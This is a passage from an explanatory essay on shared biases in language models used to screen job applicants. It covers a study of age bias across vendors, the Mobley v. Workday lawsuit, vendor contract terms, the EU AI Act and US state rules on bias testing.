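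*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) looked for the source of the overlap in ten open models from ten companies. Each model repeatedly chose between two job candidates, while the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, gender or age. They counted that candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose them less than half the time. If each model's preference had been a coin toss, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual share was 5.6% with the base models and 17.3% with the post-trained ones.

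Most of the increase probably came from the post-trained models agreeing more about skills and experience, which is what an employer would want. But their biases also became more alike. The post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates (aged 45 to 58) and 14.5% of younger ones (22 to 35). Post-training moved eight of the ten models against older candidates. In OLMo 3, the shift came from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. Companies often use the same public datasets for this step, and Bone and colleagues suggest that companies create their own.

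The study used short profiles rather than full résumés and compared only two candidates at a time. Still, an employer worried about age bias would have gained little by switching among most of these vendors.

### Arguments for a shared model

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026), which points out that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If five hotels each hire one receptionist from the same pool, five people get jobs whether or not the hotels share a ranking. With a shared ranking, the first hotel hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. The 50% figure in the five-employer example assumes that every employer rejects everyone below a fixed score, even if that leaves a job unfilled.

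Hedden and Raghavan accept that when employers share a model, it changes who is left without a job, but they see no general reason why it should make the exclusion of a whole social group more likely. If every available model ranked some group at the bottom, employers sharing one model would be certain to exclude a group, while employers using different models might not. But a shared model that ranked no group at the bottom could never exclude an entire group, whereas a mixture of such models occasionally could.

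This is a good answer to the fear that a group will get no jobs at all, but a weaker answer to a more likely harm, in which a three-point penalty moves people with foreign degrees down every employer's list. If employers used models with different biases, different people would lose out at each employer. But Bone and colleagues found that models from different vendors are mostly biased in the same direction on age, so using several vendors doesn't guarantee different biases.

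Some applicants may benefit from a shared model. Kim and colleagues ran a version of their simulation in which each firm hired one person and applicants could choose between offers. When all the firms used one model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, because the top candidates had several offers. With the shared model, sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job, compared with a sevenfold increase when firms ranked applicants at random. People with little time to apply are therefore less disadvantaged when firms share a model.

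A shared model is also worth auditing closely. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision depends on one ranking. If a hundred products use the same model, the vendor can spread the cost of millions of test outputs across those products. But Bone and colleagues warn that testing models one at a time cannot show whether several of them reject the same people.

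### How far a correction reaches

A vendor can correct a model behind an API for every customer using the current version at once. Customers on a pinned version get the correction only when they move to a newer one. Mistakes in an update spread just as quickly, as happened with the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

A correction to a model doesn't reach a downloaded copy unless the company running it installs the new version. This matters more as companies build on open-weight models, which anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports on a congressional investigation into American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. These companies include Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

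According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, and one of them summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Both companies said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing.

If Alibaba found a bias in Qwen, it might not know whom to warn. A company running a customised copy would have to hear about the correction, download the new weights, repeat its own changes and test the product again. An outside researcher who found the bias would struggle to identify who was affected, since the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much American use of models such as Qwen is hard to track. A downloaded American model would present the same problems.

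The committee is mainly concerned about security and dependence on China, not bias. It warns that removing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions, as happened with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months. A single company could probably manage that, but applicants, patients or customers would be exposed to the bias during those months.

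An audit of a downloaded copy stays relevant until the customer changes the model or the product. If the customer fine-tunes the model, even a new audit may miss a flaw. Chen and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can hide a flaw from pretraining without removing it.

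## Who is legally responsible for a bias that came with the model?

In the United States, an employer that delegates hiring to software is still responsible for discrimination, and a federal court has held that the company supplying the software can be liable too. It is less clear whether that reasoning applies to a vendor that only trained the underlying model. Vendors' contracts leave the customer responsible for how it uses a model's outputs, and the main laws on AI rarely require a vendor to tell customers about biases.

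### Three companies and one rejection

Each of the three companies involved can plausibly blame another. The hotel chain rejected the applicant with the foreign degree, but didn't know about the penalty. The software company wrote the screener's instructions, which never mentioned foreign universities. The vendor trained the model that applied the penalty, but took no part in the decision and may not have known that anyone was using the model to screen applicants.

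American discrimination law allows two kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of a characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms a protected group more than others, whatever the intention. People can't deliberately discriminate through a bias they don't know about, so a claim over an undiscovered bias will nearly always be for disparate impact.

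Many biases fall outside discrimination law, which protects characteristics such as race, sex, age, disability and national origin, but not having a foreign degree. An applicant penalised for a foreign degree would have to show that the penalty fell mainly on people of certain national origins. That seems likely, but the applicant doesn't have the data to prove it. A screener that favoured whichever résumé it read first would be unfair, but it might not break any discrimination law.

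### What the contracts say

Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers are "solely responsible for all use of the Outputs" and for judging whether an output suits their purpose. A 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement has almost the same wording. If the screener ran on an OpenAI model, the software company would have agreed to check that the scores were fit for hiring, although it couldn't see the training data. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, customers own their outputs, but ownership alone doesn't determine who is legally responsible for them.

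Vendors promise to cover some of their customers' legal costs through clauses called indemnities. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, quotes one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Anthropic's covers claims that the service or its outputs violate someone's intellectual property, and OpenAI's is also about intellectual property. Neither clause would help a customer if a rejected applicant sued it for discrimination.

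In return, Anthropic's customers agree to cover claims by outsiders that relate to the customer's inputs or to uses that break Anthropic's rules, according to the clause quoted by ConductAtlas. A résumé is an input, so Anthropic could argue that the software company must pay if a rejected applicant sues Anthropic.

These terms only divide the cost between the companies. The applicant never signed them, so they don't stop the applicant from suing any of the companies.

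A contract can also stop a customer from looking for a bias. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes a prominent law school that was about to license a generative AI product when it found a clause forbidding any "test or review" of the system. The school got the restriction removed in last-minute negotiations. Ho and colleagues suggest the clause may have been standard wording, in which case buyers with fewer lawyers may have accepted it.

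### Mobley v. Workday

The leading test case concerns Workday, which sells hiring software to employers. Workday calls itself a software vendor, but in the chain it corresponds to the software company behind the résumé screener, not to a company that trains language models for others.

Derek Mobley sued Workday in February 2023. He is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform since 2017 without getting one. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. His résumé lists his 1995 graduation from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could infer his race, sex and approximate age.

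Mobley's claims remain unproven, and Workday denies them. The company said its tools look only at job qualifications and don't make hiring decisions, according to a Reuters story that Claims Journal ran as *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). It told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him revise it. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the court allowed part of the revised complaint to proceed. Federal discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Judge Rita Lin held that a software supplier can be such an agent if employers hand it a job they would traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She rejected a separate argument that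 Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a supplier knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers using it don't know that it does. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin wrote that if the supplier couldn't be liable as an agent, it appeared that nobody would be. When a bias is undiscovered, the supplier doesn't know about it either, so a claim of intentional discrimination would fail against everyone, leaving only a claim of disparate impact.

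She also saw no reason to treat software differently from people. In an earlier case, a court had held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. Under Workday's argument, the administrator could have avoided liability by selling employers a program that did the same calculation.

At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's factual claims are true. The ruling therefore established that a company like Workday can be liable, but did not decide whether its tools discriminate. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the judge rejected the claim that Workday intended its tools to discriminate.

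### From one applicant to 15,000

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (May 16, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join his age claim. Such a group is called a collective, and people have to opt in. The test at this stage is lenient, and passing it only allows the plaintiffs to send notices. Workday objected that the group could include "hundreds of millions" of people. Lin answered that allegedly widespread discrimination was no reason to keep applicants from hearing about the case.

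Much of the argument was about whether Workday recommends anyone. One of its tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from the job posting and the application and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday said that this isn't a recommendation and that employers can turn the feature off. Lin replied that the claim covers any part the software plays in the decision, not only automatic rejections. To win, the plaintiffs will have to show a significant disparity between age groups, identify the practice behind it and prove that the practice caused it. The four-fifths rule could help them only with the disparity.

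Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't allow job applicants to claim disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument in March 2026, according to HR Dive.

Lin's next major ruling, on June 22, 2026, concerned California law. Workday argued that the state's rules don't protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside the state. Lin let the claims proceed because the plaintiffs say Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that she also held that Workday can be liable under California law for its own conduct, whether or not its customers are liable.

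The same ruling allowed a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, to screen people out. Lin dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants and a theory based on Workday's own hiring, because the plaintiffs had added them without permission.

On September 14, the plaintiffs asked to turn the lawsuit into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday responded on November 10 with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) summarises. One opposed the class action. The other asked the judge to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined.

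Workday argues there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of those people. The lawsuit now concerns three features, which Workday says two different companies built and each employer configures for itself. Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data collected for the case contains no ages. Finally, applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and at nearly 500 that hadn't.

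That last point would seriously hurt the plaintiffs' case if the features were supposed to explain most of the rejections. It is weaker evidence against a small bias, because most applications fail wherever they are sent, and a gap of two or three percentage points wouldn't show up in people's accounts of their own rejections. The missing ages matter more, since nobody can measure a gap between age groups without them. Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

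The case is not known to involve a large language model. The court described Candidate Skills Match as using artificial intelligence to read and compare text, but didn't identify the kind of model. A ruling against Workday would therefore help establish who is legally responsible for a hiring tool, but might not address a bias that came from someone else's model.

### One company further up the chain

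If the plaintiffs win and the same reasoning applies to the résumé screener, the software company could be the hotel chain's agent, because the chain gave it the job of sorting applicants. The chain gave no job to the model's vendor and may not know who the vendor is. An applicant could argue that the software company passed the job on to the vendor, but a vendor that sells a general-purpose model for thousands of uses has a much stronger defense than Workday does. A vendor that sold its own hiring product would be in roughly Workday's position.

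An applicant who sued would also struggle to collect the evidence. On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday didn't have to hand over its customers' applicant data. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that she based the decision on Workday's contract, which makes the data the customer's property. But some of those customers had already told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. If the hiring software used a language model, the plaintiffs might also need the prompt from the software company and the model version from the model's vendor.

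### What European law makes vendors disclose

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates large language models as general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2025, vendors of new models have had to prepare two sets of documents under Article 53. The set for regulators must describe, where applicable, the vendor's methods for detecting identifiable biases in its data. The set for customers must help them understand the model's capabilities and limitations and include information on the type and origin of the training data, but the Act's list of required contents for this set doesn't mention bias.

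A vendor that had found a penalty for foreign degrees could therefore give the software company every item on the list without revealing it, unless somebody counted it as a limitation. If the vendor hadn't found the penalty, it would appear in neither set. Vendors of free, open-weight models don't have to produce either set unless the models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Vendors of models that powerful must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the Act's preamble includes harmful bias and discrimination among its examples of such risks.

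The Act deals with bias more directly in its rules for high-risk uses, which include hiring. These rules apply mainly to the software company, because it puts the finished product on the market. It has to examine its data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

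### What American governments ask for

A July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI" principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The order is mainly about political bias, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not promote. Guidance from the White House budget office in December 2025 tells agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards and for a way to report outputs that break the principles. A model could meet these requirements and still mark down foreign degrees, and the hotel chain has no right to see what the vendor gave the government.

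Other federal rules are more useful for finding unknown biases. According to Ho and colleagues, agencies have to test "high-impact" AI under realistic conditions before using it and keep monitoring it afterwards. Their contracts must not prevent this. A federal agency therefore couldn't have accepted the clause that the law school nearly signed.

Federal enforcement against disparate impact has weakened. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, reports that an executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give it lower priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination, had supported Mobley earlier in the case. It cited its own guidance on AI, which was later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits,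 as Mobley did.

Several states and New York City have added rules of their own.

| Place | Main rule on bias in hiring | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, can count in a discrimination case | In force since October 1, 2025 |
| Colorado | The 2024 act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against discrimination | Superseded by SB 26-189, signed May 14, 2026 |
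| Connecticut | Using an automated tool is no defence against a discrimination claim | In force since October 1, 2026; fuller notice duties start October 1, 2027 |
| Illinois | Employers may not use AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York City | Employers need a yearly independent bias audit and must notify candidates | Enforced since July 2023 |

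*Dates for Colorado's new act, Connecticut, Illinois and New York City from Mills.*

Colorado's 2024 act came closest to requiring the warning that the software company needs. If a developer learned that its high-risk system had probably caused discrimination, it would have had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general and the deployers it knew of. Colorado postponed the act to June 30, 2026 and replaced it before then, so the duty never took effect in that form.

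Most of the other rules apply to employers. New York City's audits compare applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so an audited tool could still have an age bias, the subject of Mobley's largest claim so far. The city has also done little to enforce the audit law. Mills reports that state auditors called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, after finding misdirected complaints and superficial reviews of the published audits.

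### Does the risk of a lawsuit encourage testing?

Disparate impact does not require intent, so a company that avoids testing can still be liable for bias that testing would have found. CDF Labor Law, which advises employers, recommends regular testing as the best way to catch a problem before a plaintiff or regulator does. It also warns that if an employer fails to keep data on adverse impact, a plaintiff or enforcement agency may be able to infer it from the missing records. Under the rules in California and Connecticut, good testing may also help an employer in a dispute.

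The opposing argument is that a test can create evidence against the company that ran it. If the software company finds the penalty and keeps selling the screener, an applicant can argue that the discrimination has become deliberate. That would be expensive, because the main federal law on job discrimination allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination. Courts take an interest in what a company knew. Beeler, for example, ordered Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce because they were relevant to its "knowledge of potential demographic disparities", as quoted by Maatman and colleagues.

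Some invented figures show when each argument wins. Suppose the software company thinks there is a 20% chance ($p$) that its screener has an unlawful bias. A test costs \$20,000 ($c$), correcting a bias costs \$200,000 ($f$), and losing a lawsuit would cost \$5 million ($D$). If $q$ is the chance that an uncorrected bias leads to such a loss, and testing and correction always work, testing pays when

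$$c + pf < pqD$$

Testing a new product is then worthwhile if $q$ is above 6%. But suppose the product has already rejected many people, and finding the bias would add 20 percentage points to the chance of paying another \$5 million for those past decisions. This adds \$200,000 to the expected cost of testing, so testing is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 26%.

The risk of a lawsuit encourages testing before a product goes on sale more than testing once it is in use. But much of what a customer needs to test, such as the real prompts and documents, exists only then. The chance of a lawsuit is also probably low. Experts cited by Claims Journal say there have been few such cases, possibly because many applicants don't know when employers use AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

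Lawyers can reduce the legal risk of testing by keeping the results secret. In the same order of May 2026, Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias-testing data, so the company didn't have to give it to the plaintiffs. Workday's lawyers had selected the data for the purpose of legal advice, and the company had not submitted it to any regulator. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, the privilege also covered the testing code and results, and Lin upheld the ruling on June 24.

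Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, recommends the arrangement as a model for other companies. It warns that routine tests run to comply with regulations may not qualify, and advises keeping them separate from tests run for legal advice. It also tells companies not to cite good results in court unless they are willing to hand over the data. They have more freedom outside court, since Beeler held that mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet didn't oblige Workday to show anyone the results.

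Privilege probably leads to more testing, because a company has less to fear from what it finds. If the company then corrects the bias, applicants benefit without hearing about it. But if it doesn't, the bias stays hidden from everyone downstream. A vendor that kept its test results privileged could know that its model penalizes foreign degrees while the software company and the hotel chain went on using it.

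None of this shows which effect is larger in practice. That may depend on how much credit a company gets for testing openly. Mills reports, for example, that Connecticut's human rights commission may consider anti-bias testing but doesn't have to, so an employer there can't know in advance whether publishing a bad result would help or hurt it.
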